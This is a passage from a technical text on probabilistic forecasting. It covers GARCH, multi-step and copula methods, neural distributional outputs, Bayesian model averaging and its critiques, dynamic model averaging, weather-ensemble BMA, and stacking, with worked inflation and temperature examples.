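None of these methods was designed only for time series. Rigby and Stasinopoulos assume that observations are independent given the predictors and any random effects. For a time series, the predictors must therefore capture the dependence from one period to the next. Typical predictors are the latest outcomes, the size of recent errors and the season. For example, Gebetsberger and colleagues add a sine and a cosine of the day of the year to the equation for the mean temperature.

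The best-known regression for a changing variance uses only the past of the series. In a GARCH model (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), the variance of the next error is

σₜ² = ω + α·eₜ₋₁² + β·σₜ₋₁².

The two predictors are the last squared error and the last variance. With ω = 0.05, α = 0.15 and β = 0.75, the long-run variance is 0.05/(1 − 0.15 − 0.75) = 0.5, which is a standard deviation of 0.71. If inflation then comes out 2 points away from its forecast, the next variance is

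0.05 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.025,

and the standard deviation rises to 1.01. After that, the expected variance moves 10% of the way back to 0.5 each quarter, so half the increase is gone after about seven quarters. This is how GARCH reproduces clusters of volatile periods. Ciarreta and colleagues note that such models concentrate on the mean and variance and may miss skewness and heavy tails. A GARCH model also learns of turbulence only after a large error has occurred, whereas a regression with outside predictors may give earlier warning.

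Gneiting and colleagues fitted EMOS only to the most recent days so that it could adapt to changing conditions, and they tried training windows of 19 to 62 days. Forecast errors fell sharply as the window grew to about 30 days, stayed level until 45 and then rose slowly. They chose a 40-day window. The best length depends on the variable and the season, and a model with explicit seasonal terms can use several years of data instead.

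A forgetting factor gives a smoother version of the window. The algorithm in Hirsch (2025), *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, stores running sums of products of the predictors and outcomes. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm multiplies the old sums by the forgetting factor γ, adds the new products and updates the coefficients. With γ = 0.99, an observation loses half its weight after 69 periods. The algorithm never revisits earlier data, which makes frequent updating practical for large models.

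### Forecasting several steps ahead

A direct forecast uses a separate regression for each horizon. Gebetsberger and colleagues fitted 311 of them, one for each combination of weather station and lead time. At the Alpine site, the errors had heavier tails at night than during the day, a difference that a single model for all lead times could easily have missed.

An iterated forecast applies a one-step model repeatedly. The forecaster draws a value for the next quarter, treats it as observed, draws a value for the following quarter, and continues to the end of the horizon. Repeating this 1,000 times gives 1,000 paths. This works for any distributional regression with lagged outcomes if the forecaster also simulates the other predictors or has forecasts of them.

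Iteration can magnify small errors. Suppose inflation keeps 80% of its distance from the mean each quarter, but the estimate is 90%. After eight quarters, the expected remaining distance is 17% of the original, but the estimated model gives 43%. Direct regressions do not compound errors in this way, but each needs its own coefficient estimates, and the forecasts at neighbouring horizons may be inconsistent. They also do not model how the errors at different horizons move together, which a planner needs to know to forecast a four-quarter total.

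**Joint distributions.** One solution is to model several periods with a single multivariate distribution. For two periods, the errors could be

e₁ = u₁ and e₂ = 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are independent with standard deviation 1. Both errors then have standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Any values of the coefficients produce a valid covariance matrix, so each coefficient can have its own regression equation. This construction is known as the Cholesky decomposition.

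Hirsch uses this parameterization, among others, to model the 24 hourly electricity prices of the next day. The covariance matrix has 300 distinct entries, so the model would need thousands of coefficients if each entry depended on ten predictors. Hirsch therefore starts with a simple form of dependence, adds complexity in stages, and allows the fit to stop early. A penalty also sets unhelpful coefficients to zero.

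**Copulas.** A copula joins separate forecasts without changing them. It is a joint distribution for the PIT values of the different periods, each of which is uniform on its own. To simulate a path from a normal copula, the forecaster:

1. draws one correlated normal value for each period,
2. converts each value into a probability with the standard normal CDF,
3. reads off the quantile at that probability from the period's own predictive distribution.

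If the probabilities for two quarters are 0.95 and 0.80, the path consists of the first quarter's 95% quantile and the second quarter's 80% quantile. Each quarter's distribution can come from a different family, or from quantile regression. The correlations usually come from the PIT values of past forecasts.

The choice of copula affects how often extreme values occur together. In a normal copula with correlation 0.8, if one period exceeds its 90% quantile, the other does so 56% of the time. This probability falls to 38% at the 99% quantile and approaches zero at more extreme quantiles. A normal copula will therefore understate the risk of an extreme total if crises tend to last for several quarters. A Student's t copula keeps some of this dependence however extreme the values are.

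The Schaake shuffle achieves something similar without a formula. It takes the same number of samples for each period and reorders them to match the rank order of the values in past sequences. If the third past sequence had the highest value of all the sequences at both noon and one o'clock, the third simulated path receives the highest sample for each of those hours. The method can only reproduce dependence patterns that appear in the past sequences.

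### Neural networks with probabilistic outputs

A neural network can replace the lines and curves in any of these regressions. The form of its output and the score it minimizes in training make it probabilistic.

- **Parameters.** The network outputs a mean and a second number, which an exponential function converts into a positive standard deviation. Training on the log score or the CRPS makes this a GAMLSS with very flexible equations, and the tails still come from the chosen family.
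- **Quantiles.** The network outputs several quantiles and minimizes their total pinball loss. It can avoid crossing by producing the lowest quantile and then a series of positive increments.
- **Mixtures.** A mixture density network outputs the weights, means and standard deviations of several normal distributions. Three components require nine outputs. The forecast can have two peaks, for example when a storm may or may not arrive.
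- **Samples.** The network turns random noise into possible outcomes, as in engression.

Klein notes that a mixture of enough normal distributions can approximate any smooth density. This flexibility makes overfitting easy. If one component is centred on a single training outcome and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the log score on that case improves without limit. Setting a minimum standard deviation prevents this.

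Training on the log score can also produce forecasts that are too wide. Roordink and Hess report in *Scoring rule nets* that networks fitted by maximum likelihood sometimes overestimate the variance badly, mainly when they forecast several variables together. The energy score is the usual alternative, but it is insensitive to wrong correlations.

Besher and colleagues also cover generative models that can sample whole paths. Normalizing flows pass noise through a sequence of reversible transformations, so they are closely related to transformation models and can calculate a density. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data in many small steps, and they forecast by applying these steps to pure noise. Some recent networks are pretrained on large collections of series, but their outputs take the same forms.

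### Combining forecasts within one regression

A single distributional regression uses one choice of predictors, equations and family. It does not average over models, so the spread of its predictive distribution leaves out uncertainty about that choice. A mixture density network is also a single model, because it estimates its components together rather than as competing forecasts.

A regression can nevertheless combine other models' forecasts by taking them as predictors, as EMOS does with the members of an ensemble. For inflation, the two equations could be

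mean = a + b₁·m₁ + b₂·m₂,

variance = c + d·(m₁ − m₂)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the means that Models A and B forecast. With a = 0, b₁ = 0.6, b₂ = 0.4, c = 0.3 and d = 0.5, forecasts of 2 and 3 percent give a normal distribution with mean 2.4 and standard deviation 0.89. If both models had forecast 2.4, the standard deviation would have been 0.55. The coefficients describe how useful each forecast has been alongside the other. They are not the probabilities that the models are right, and they need not be positive or add up to 1.

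The combined forecast has the shape of the distribution family chosen for the regression. Suppose half the members of a weather ensemble forecast 0 degrees and the other half 10, depending on whether a cold front arrives. With equal coefficients and no bias, EMOS centres its normal distribution on 5 degrees, although no member forecasts a temperature near 5. A weighted mixture of the members' separate distributions would keep one peak near 0 and another near 10.

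## Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) mixes several models' distributions, weighting each by the probability that its model is the true one, given the data.

### The law of total probability

Suppose that exactly one of the models M₁, …, M_K generated the data D, but the forecaster does not know which. The law of total probability then gives the density of the next value y:

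p(y | D) = Σ p(y | Mₖ, D) × p(Mₖ | D).

The first factor is model k's own predictive density, averaged over the plausible values of its parameters. The second is the posterior probability of model k, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

p(Mₖ | D) = p(D | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(D | Mⱼ) × p(Mⱼ).

Here p(Mₖ) is the prior probability, which states how plausible the forecaster found the model before seeing the data. The other term, p(D | Mₖ), is the marginal likelihood. It is the probability the model gave to the observed data, averaged over the prior for its parameters θ:

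p(D | Mₖ) = ∫ p(D | θ, Mₖ) × p(θ | Mₖ) dθ.

Models A and B for inflation have no unknown parameters, so their marginal likelihoods are their densities at the outcome of 2.8, which are 0.22 and 0.39. If the forecaster gives each model a prior probability of one half, the posterior probability of Model A is 0.22/(0.22 + 0.39) = 0.36, and that of Model B is 0.64.

If both models issue the same forecasts for the next quarter, the mixture has a mean of 0.36 × 2 + 0.64 × 3 = 2.64. Its variance has two parts:

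- The variance within the models is the weighted average of their own variances, 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.73.
- The variance between the models measures how far their means lie from the mixture's mean. It is 0.36 × (2 − 2.64)² + 0.64 × (3 − 2.64)² = 0.23.

The mixture's total variance is 0.96, compared with 0.25 for Model A alone and 1 for Model B alone, so averaging can widen or narrow a forecast. The probability of inflation above 3% is 33% under the mixture, 2% under Model A and 50% under Model B.

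### The marginal likelihood as a running score

The joint probability of a series of outcomes is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The marginal likelihood of a time series is therefore a product of one-step-ahead predictive densities:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | Mₖ) = p(y₁ | Mₖ) × p(y₂ | y₁, Mₖ) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, Mₖ).

Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, credit this form to the statistician Philip Dawid. Each factor uses only earlier data, as in a rolling backtest that starts before the first observation. Minus the logarithm of the product is the model's total log score in that backtest, so

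odds of A against B = prior odds × exp(B's total log score − A's total log score).

Suppose that inflation is 2.1 in the following quarter, close to Model A's mean. The weights then change as follows:

| | Before any data | After 2.8 | After 2.8 and 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log score of Model A | 0 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| Total log score of Model B | 0 | 0.94 | 2.26 |
| Total log score of BMA | 0 | 1.18 | 1.98 |
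| Weight of Model A | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Weight of Model B | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

The product form also explains why BMA needs no separate penalty for complexity. A model with many unknown parameters makes wide or inaccurate forecasts until there are enough data to estimate those parameters well, and the resulting poor scores stay in its total.

Outside simple cases, the marginal likelihood has no closed-form formula. *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is an average over the prior for the parameters, whereas a forecast is an average over the posterior. The posterior draws used for forecasting therefore don't give the marginal likelihood directly. Averaging the likelihood over draws from the prior is valid but inefficient, because most of those draws fit the data badly and a few dominate the average.

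### In what sense BMA is optimal

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) state in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that BMA is optimal if the prior is correct. This means that if we repeatedly draw a model according to the prior probabilities, draw its parameters from their priors, and generate data from it, no other use of the data gives a better expected score on average than BMA.

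By the definition of a proper score, a forecaster who believes the models' weights and distributions expects no other forecast to score better than the mixture. With weights of 0.36 and 0.64, the expected log score (lower is better) is 1.37 for the mixture, 1.46 for Model B alone and 2.96 for Model A alone. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) shows that the posterior probabilities are also the weights with the best expected log score when one of the models is true.

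The result depends on the strong assumptions that the list includes the true model and that the priors for both models and parameters match the process that generated them. We can check these assumptions only in a computer simulation.

A weaker guarantee holds for any data, even if every model is wrong. The density that BMA gives to the whole series is Σ p(Mₖ) × p(D | Mₖ), which is at least as large as any of its terms. The total log score of BMA can therefore exceed that of model k by at most −log p(Mₖ). With two models and equal priors, the limit is 0.69, however long the series is. In the table, BMA is 0.22 behind Model A after two quarters. With 16,384 models and equal priors, the limit is 9.7, or about 0.1 per forecast over 100 quarters.

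### Sensitivity to the priors for parameters

With plenty of data, a vague prior for a single model's parameters usually has little effect on the estimates, but the same prior can completely change the weights in BMA.

Suppose one model of inflation includes the oil price and another does not. In 80 quarters of data, the estimated effect of the oil price is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10. The prior for the effect is normal with mean zero, the error variance is known, and the two models have equal prior probabilities.

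| Prior standard deviation of the effect | Posterior mean of the effect | Odds for the oil model | Weight of the oil model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 8.6 to 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.90 to 1 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.09 to 1 | 8% |

The estimate of the effect barely changes, but each tenfold widening of the prior cuts the odds to about a tenth. In a similar example from Yao and colleagues, widening an already flat prior by a factor of 10 or 100 divides the model's posterior probability by about the same factor.

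The running score shows that the loss occurs in the earliest forecasts, which are far too wide if the prior allows effects of 100 or more. Within a few quarters, the data narrow the range of plausible effects, and the forecasts become almost the same under all three priors. The early loss remains in the total log score, which rises by about 2.3 for each tenfold widening of the prior.

One remedy is to leave the early forecasts out of the marginal likelihood. Yao describes intrinsic BMA, which uses a small part of the data to turn a vague prior into a usable one, computes the marginal likelihood on the rest, and averages the weights over different choices of that part. This also allows improper priors, which do not integrate to 1 and which ordinary BMA can't use.

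### The BIC approximation

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids both the integral and the choice of a prior. For a model with k parameters, n observations and a maximized likelihood of L,

BIC = k log n − 2 log L,

and the approximate weight of each model is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−BIC/2). An additional parameter must therefore raise the maximized log likelihood by more than ½ log n to increase a model's weight. With 80 quarters, this threshold is 2.19.

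In the oil example, the estimated effect is three standard errors from zero, which raises the log likelihood by 4.5. The odds for the oil model are then exp(4.5 − 2.19), or about 10 to 1, close to the exact result for a prior standard deviation of 1. The two results are close because BIC corresponds roughly to a prior with as much information as a single observation, which here would have a standard deviation of √80 × 0.10 = 0.89. Using BIC therefore implies a choice of prior, and a forecaster with good reason to expect a small effect could do better with a narrower one. BIC also leaves out terms that stay constant as the sample grows, so its odds can be wrong by a constant factor even in large samples.

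*10.2 The Gaussian linear model*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, uses software for this approximation based on Raftery (1995). Its example has ten candidate predictors and therefore 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible regressions, few enough to compute the weight of each.

### Searching over many models

Every additional candidate predictor doubles the number of possible models. Koop and Korobilis (2011), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, consider 14 predictors of US inflation, such as unemployment, housing starts and survey expectations, which give 16,384 possible models. Fifty predictors would give about 10¹⁵.

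Since a computer can't fit that many models, analysts need a way to find those with appreciable weight. Occam's window discards models that are far less probable than the best one found. Another method, Markov chain Monte Carlo model composition, wanders through the list at random:

1. Start with any model, and propose one that adds or drops a single predictor.
2. Compute the ratio of the proposed model's posterior probability to the current model's. If the ratio is above 1, move to the proposed model. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
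3. Repeat many times. The share of steps spent at each model estimates its posterior probability.

Computing the ratio in step 2 doesn't require a sum over all the models. The walk can still get stuck, for instance when two predictors are close substitutes and swapping them would require passing through a model with neither. In a comment on the tutorial *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999), Merlise Clyde wrote that large problems with correlated predictors were still a challenge, both for computation and for the choice of priors.

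Priors over models also need care. Giving all 16,384 models the same probability amounts to a strong belief in medium-sized models, because 82% of them have between five and nine predictors. Near-duplicates cause a related problem. Suppose someone adds nine copies of Model A to the two inflation models and gives all eleven equal prior probabilities. After the outcome of 2.8, Model A and its copies have a combined weight of 85%, compared with 36% without the copies, although the copies add no information. Yao warns that BMA can perform disastrously with many similar weak models. Splitting one model's prior probability among its copies solves the problem for exact duplicates, but it is harder to decide how to treat models that are only similar.

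### When none of the models is true

Statisticians call a problem M-closed if one of the candidate models is true and M-open if none is. The terms come from José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, who also named an intermediate case, M-complete, in which the forecaster can describe the true process but prefers to work with simpler models. Economic and weather forecasting are almost always M-open.

In the M-open case, BMA still computes the weights as if one model were true. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the model with the best expected log score, which is the one closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. A small advantage is enough, because BMA adds up the log scores. If one model's log score is better by 0.1 on average, its total is ahead by 2 after 20 observations and by 10 after 100, so the odds in its favour grow from exp(2), or about 7 to 1, to exp(10), or about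 22,000 to 1.

These odds compare the models only with one another. A model can win by 22,000 to 1 and still forecast badly.

If a fair coin toss decides each quarter whether inflation follows Model A's distribution or Model B's, neither model is true, since each describes only about half of the quarters. The correct forecast distribution is an equal mixture of the two.

| Forecast | Expected log score | Probability of inflation above 3% |
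|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.48 | 2% |
| Model B | 1.48 | 50% |
| Equal mixture | 1.30 | 26% |

BMA with equal prior probabilities starts with the ideal forecast and then moves away from it. Model B's log score is better by about 1 per quarter, because the narrow Model A scores very badly in quarters when inflation follows Model B. After 100 quarters, Model A's weight is almost certainly negligible, and the forecast overstates the risk of high inflation by a factor of nearly two. The guarantee about total log scores still holds, but only relative to the best single model, and a mixture can score better than that model.

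### Minka's argument that BMA is not combination

Domingos (2000) compared BMA with methods for combining models on benchmark data. BMA performed worst, and he suggested that it might be flawed. Minka (2002) replied in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* that the results were unsurprising because BMA was never meant to combine models. It is a soft form of model selection, in which the weights represent uncertainty about which single model generated all the data. More data reduce that uncertainty, so the weights should concentrate on one model.

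Minka's example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is a candidate model that assigns the points inside it to the class, and the three models are nearly equally accurate. A vote with equal weights classifies every point correctly, but BMA concentrates its weight on the circle that fits slightly better than the others, and its accuracy falls as the training set grows. Minka adds that if two models had error rates of 20% and 19.99%, BMA would eventually give all its weight to the second. If both models gave their chosen class a probability of 80%, it would take about 50,000 cases on average for the odds in favor of the second model to reach 1,000 to 1.

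His remedy is to apply Bayesian methods to a different question, namely which weighted combination of the models generated the data. For inflation, the forecaster would treat the weight w of Model A as an unknown parameter with, for example, a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The likelihood of w in each quarter is

w × (density under A) + (1 − w) × (density under B).

After the outcome of 2.8, the posterior mean of w is 0.45, whereas the BMA weight is 0.36. In the coin-toss case, w would converge to 0.5. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues take up this idea in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*.

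Writers sometimes use "model averaging" and "forecast combination" interchangeably, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) observe in *Forecast combinations*. Their paper reserves "forecast combination" for combining forecasts from any source, including human experts, to produce a better forecast.

### Other Bayesian replies

According to *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018), Bayesian updating remains justified in the M-open case if the user wants the model closest to the data in Kullback-Leibler divergence. However, when the divergence is large, that model can still describe the central part of the distribution poorly. In the coin-toss example, model B wins because it handles high inflation better, although its distribution is far too wide for half of the quarters.

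Yao and colleagues would ideally replace the list of models with one larger model that includes them all as special cases. For inflation, this could be a model that switches between a calm and a turbulent state with an estimated probability. The coin-toss case would then be M-closed. But such a model takes effort to design and fit, and a larger list or model may still leave out the true data-generating process.

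For a regression, the obvious larger model includes every predictor. In another comment on the 1999 tutorial, David Draper tested this model on data with 251 observations and 13 predictors of body fat. Its 90% intervals covered 86.4% of the held-out cases, which was better than any of the tutorial's standard methods for selecting predictors, though not better than BMA. On artificial data with the same structure but ten times as many cases, coverage rose to 89.2%. Draper concluded that averaging helps less when observations far outnumber predictors.

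Including every predictor works only with a suitable prior. Suppose all predictors are uncorrelated and have standard deviation 1, and each coefficient has an independent normal prior with standard deviation 1. With one predictor, the prior standard deviation of the predicted mean is 1. With 14 predictors it is √14, or about 3.7, so the larger model's prior implies much larger swings in inflation, even though the prior for each coefficient seems reasonable on its own.

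Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, recommend predictively consistent priors, which keep the spread of these prior predictions stable as a model grows. In the example, the prior variance of each coefficient would be 1/14. In their simulations, large models with such priors usually predicted new data at least as well as smaller selected models. They suggest that when a smaller model predicts better, the larger model's prior may be at fault. If so, part of the apparent need to average over subsets of predictors also comes from poor priors. However, a better prior can't add a feature that every candidate model lacks.

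*A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) changes the prior weights of the models, giving overoptimistic models lower weights and conservative models higher ones. It then penalizes final weights in proportion to their divergence from the prior weights. A constant sets how much influence the prior weights have relative to the data. The paper's appendix presents the method as a modification of BMA.

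### Dynamic model averaging

Ordinary BMA assumes that the same model generated every observation. In a long series, a model may forecast well in one decade and poorly in the next, but a large early lead can keep that model's weight near 1 for years after another model has begun to forecast better.

In principle, the forecaster could specify the probability of switching from each model to every other. For 16,384 models, that is a table of 268 million probabilities. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler replace the table with a single number α, the forgetting factor, which is slightly below 1. In each period, the forecaster:

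1. raises every model's weight to the power α and rescales the weights to add up to 1, which makes them slightly more equal,
2. uses these weights to mix the models' forecasts of the next value,
3. multiplies each weight by the model's predictive density at the outcome, and rescales again.

They also add a tiny constant to the weights in step 1, so that a single outlier cannot reduce a model's weight to exactly zero. Apart from this constant, and with equal initial weights, the log odds between two models are a discounted sum of their past differences in log score, with the difference from j periods ago weighted αʲ times as much as the latest one. With α = 1, the method is ordinary BMA.

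If one model has a constant advantage of d per period, the log odds level off at d/(1 − α). The table shows the effect for quarterly data with d = 0.1.

| Forgetting factor | Influence of a score from five years ago | Highest odds for the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | no limit |
| 0.99 | 82% | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 7 to 1 |

Koop and Korobilis consider forgetting factors between 0.95 and 0.99 reasonable for quarterly inflation. The choice within this range makes a large difference. At 0.99, a small steady advantage still gives one model nearly all the weight, though more slowly than without forgetting, while at 0.95 the same advantage leaves the weaker model with about 12%.

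The coefficients within each model can change too. A second forgetting factor, λ, discounts old data in estimating them, as in the online regressions described earlier. *Forgetting Approaches to Improve Forecasting*, a working paper from the Bank of Portugal, describes this as a way to stop the estimates from converging. Both forms of forgetting need only simple formulas, which matters when observations arrive quickly. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler designed the method for a mill that rolled metal strips to a target thickness and took a measurement every 4 centimetres, or every 40 milliseconds at a typical speed. They found that moderate changes to the forgetting factor made little difference there.

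Forgetting helps when the best model changes, but it does not solve the problem Minka described. In the coin-toss case with α = 0.95, Model B's discounted lead would average about 20, so Model B would usually have almost all the weight, even though the right weights are always one half each.

### BMA for weather ensembles

The best-known use of BMA in weather forecasting avoids this collapse, but it does so by changing what the weights mean. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, start from the five-member Pacific Northwest ensemble described earlier. Each member is a single number, such as a temperature, so they first turn it into a distribution. If fₖ is the forecast of member k, the predictive density is

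p(y | f₁, …, f₅) = Σ wₖ × N(y; aₖ + bₖfₖ, σ²).

The coefficients aₖ and bₖ correct each member's bias. The normal density around the corrected forecast describes the error that would remain if that member were the best. The standard deviation σ is the same for all members. A normal density suits temperature and pressure, but wind speed and rainfall need other distributions.

As with EMOS, the training data come from a sliding window, here of 25 days. The fit then proceeds as follows:

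1. For each member, regress the observations on the forecasts to find aₖ and bₖ.
2. Guess the weights and σ.
3. For every place and day in the window, calculate the probability that each member was the best one, given the observation and the current guess. This is the member's weight times its density at the observation, divided by the sum of these products over all members.
4. Set each member's new weight to the average of its probabilities, and set the new σ² to the average squared error, weighted by the same probabilities.
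5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle, then adjust σ to give the best CRPS on the training data.

Steps 3 and 4 are the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting models with unobserved quantities. Here, those quantities are the identities of the best members. The algorithm raises the likelihood at every pass but may stop at a local maximum, so the result can depend on the initial guess. The likelihood also relies on the assumption that errors at different places and times are independent. Raftery and colleagues admit that this is unlikely to be true but expect the assumption to have little effect on the estimates.

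The 48-hour temperature forecast for Packwood, Washington, on 12 June 2000 shows the mixture at work:

| Source of the member's starting conditions | Forecast after bias correction (kelvin) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| US weather service, AVN | 285.2 | 0.38 |
| US weather service, ETA | 291.2 | 0.27 |
| US weather service, NGM | 292.4 | 0.03 |
| Canadian Meteorological Centre | 290.8 | 0.24 |
| US Navy | 285.5 | 0.08 |

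The density had one peak for the two colder members and another for the three warmer ones. The observed temperature was 292.6, above every member's forecast but within the mixture's 90% interval.

A member can be accurate and still receive a low weight. Over the training period, the NGM member had a typical error of 3.22 kelvin, smaller than the Canadian member's 3.36, but its weight was only 0.03. As in the EMOS example, the three members from the US weather service made very similar forecasts, so the NGM member added little information.

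The variance of the mixture again has two parts:

predictive variance = variance between the corrected forecasts + σ².

For Packwood on that day, the first part was about 8.5, mostly because of the gap between the cold and warm groups. This decomposition shows why an ensemble's spread can help predict the size of the error from day to day but still be too small, since it leaves out the error around even the best member. The observed temperature fell within the ensemble's range only 29% of the time, whereas a calibrated ensemble of five would be expected to contain it two thirds of the time.

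EMOS estimates how much the ensemble spread contributes to the predictive variance, but the BMA mixture always includes the full variance between the corrected forecasts. This is a disadvantage if the members differ more than their errors justify.

### Why the weather version is a fitted mixture

Textbook BMA assumes that one model is right for the entire series, so the likelihood of the data is

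Σₖ wₖ × [pₖ(y₁) × pₖ(y₂) × … × pₖ(yₙ)],

where wₖ is the prior probability of model k. In the weather version, a different member can be the best at each place and on each day. The likelihood is then

[Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y₁)] × [Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y₂)] × … × [Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yₙ)],

and the weights are parameters, which the analyst chooses to make this product as large as possible. Raftery and colleagues call their model a finite mixture, although they also describe the weights as posterior probabilities.

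The two likelihoods give different weights from the same data. With equal starting weights, Model A has a probability of 0.36 after the outcome of 2.8 alone and 0.75 after an outcome of 2.1 alone. Textbook BMA multiplies the evidence from the two quarters, which gives Model A a weight of 0.63. The EM algorithm averages the two probabilities in its first pass, which gives 0.55, and further passes raise the weight to 0.90. Two observations are far too few to fit a weight reliably, and textbook BMA is more cautious here because it starts from a prior.

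With a long record, the comparison reverses, and in the coin-toss case textbook BMA ends up giving all the weight to Model B, while the fitted weights approach one half each. A fitted weight therefore estimates how often a member is the best, and more data make that estimate more precise without pushing it towards 0 or 1. The fitted weights minimize the log score of a linear pool on the training data. Stacking uses a similar criterion, but scores each model on data not used to fit it.

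## Combining forecasts when no model is true

When every candidate model is wrong, the probability that a model is true is a poor guide to how much weight its forecast deserves. The alternative is to choose weights by how well the combined forecast performs. Most combinations are linear pools, in which the combined CDF is

F(y) = w₁F₁(y) + … + w_K F_K(y),

with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The same weights also mix the densities. BMA is the linear pool whose weights are posterior probabilities. Another linear pool gives every model the same weight, which is often hard to beat in practice.

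### The optimal pool

Hall and Mitchell proposed in 2007 choosing the weights that bring the pool as close as possible to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The true distribution is unknown, but Wang and colleagues explain that with enough data it suffices to choose the weights with the best average log score on past forecasts. Geweke and Amisano developed the theory in 2011 under the name "optimal prediction pools".

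Let aₜ and bₜ be the densities that Models A and B gave, in advance, to the inflation rate of quarter t. The optimal weight w of Model A maximizes

Σ log(w aₜ + (1 − w) bₜ).

This weight need not collapse to 0 or 1. If all the weight is on Model B and a little is moved to Model A, the sum changes in proportion to Σ (aₜ/bₜ − 1), so Model A gets a positive weight whenever the ratio aₜ/bₜ averages more than 1. BMA instead selects between the models by the average logarithm of this ratio, which can be negative even when the average ratio is well above 1.

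In the coin-toss case, where inflation follows each model's distribution half the time, the log ratio of Model A's density to Model B's averages about −1, so BMA's weight on Model A approaches zero. But the ratio itself averages 1.84, because Model A's density is more than three times Model B's when inflation is near 2 percent. The optimal pool therefore gives both models positive weight, and its estimated weights approach one half each as data accumulate. If Model B were true, the ratio would average exactly 1, and the optimal weight of Model A would be zero.

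The criterion depends only on the density of the whole pool, so nine extra copies of Model A would share its weight and leave the forecast unchanged. Under BMA with equal priors, the extra copies would change the forecast.

### Stacking

The optimal pool needs densities from models that had not yet seen the outcome. Stacking obtains them by cross-validation. Statisticians first used it in the 1990s to combine point forecasts, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions:

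1. Remove one observation, fit every model to the rest, and record the density each model gives to the removed observation.
2. Repeat this for all n observations. With K models, the result is a table of n rows and K columns.
3. Find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that give the mixture the best average log score over the rows.
4. Refit every model to all the data, and mix their predictive distributions with these weights.

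Done directly, step 1 requires n fits of each model. Yao and colleagues avoid most of them by fitting each model once and reweighting its posterior draws. Draws that give the removed observation a low density get more weight, because that observation had pulled the posterior away from them. A few draws can then dominate the average, so Yao and colleagues smooth the largest 20% of the weights with a fitted Pareto distribution. If the distribution's shape parameter exceeds 0.7 for an observation, the approximation is unreliable for that observation, and they refit the model without it.

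Other proper scores, such as the CRPS, can replace the log score in step 3. Minimizing the squared error of the combined mean is not enough, because many different mixtures have the same mean.

A simpler method, pseudo-BMA, replaces the log marginal likelihood with the sum of each model's leave-one-out log scores. This removes most of the sensitivity to vague priors, but the weights still collapse onto one model as the sums grow. Yao and colleagues therefore average the weights over random reweightings of the observations, and they recommend this version when stacking takes too much computation. For example, if one of two models leads by 2 in total log score, with a standard error of 3, plain pseudo-BMA gives it a weight of 0.88, while averaging over a normal distribution for the lead gives about 0.72.

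### From leave-one-out to leave-future-out

Leave-one-out validation is unsuitable for evaluating time-series forecasts because it uses later observations to predict earlier ones. Suppose inflation is a random walk whose shocks have standard deviation 0.5. Someone who knows the quarters on both sides of a missing one can estimate it with an error standard deviation of 0.35, but the error in forecasting the next quarter has a standard deviation of 0.5. Weights chosen by leave-one-out may therefore favour models that are good at filling gaps. Later data also improve the parameter estimates, but a forecaster would not have had those data.

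Leave-future-out validation fixes this by filling the table with results from a rolling backtest. Each horizon needs its own table, because a model that forecasts well one quarter ahead may forecast poorly four quarters ahead. Geweke and Amisano's pool already used forecasts made in sequence, so for time series it is essentially stacking with leave-future-out validation.

The drawback is a shorter table, whose early rows come from models fitted to little data. In the coin-toss case, where the right weight is 0.5, the standard error of the fitted weight is about 0.18 with 20 independent forecasts and 0.08 with 100. A forecaster with 20 rows could easily end up with a weight of 0.2 or 0.8. Wang and colleagues report that Pauwels and Vasnev found optimal weights inferior in short samples and recommended a long training record.

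### Steadier weights for short records

One way to stabilize the weights is to give them a prior. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, define a distribution over the weights,

posterior(w) ∝ exp(−η × total CRPS of the pool with weights w) × prior(w).

This is a Gibbs posterior, in which a score replaces the likelihood. Older scores can count for less, as in dynamic model averaging. The forecaster uses the posterior mean of the weights. The learning rate η determines how strongly the data affect the weights. With a uniform prior for Model A's weight and the single outcome of 2.8, the posterior mean falls from 0.50 to 0.48 if η is 1 and to 0.28 if η is 15. Theory does not fix η, so the analyst must tune it. Wadsworth and Niemi used 15 in one simulation and 1 in their analysis of real forecasts.

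The prior can also favour equal weights. In simulated epidemics with four forecasting models, a prior concentrated around equal weights gave better average scores than a flat prior in most weeks.

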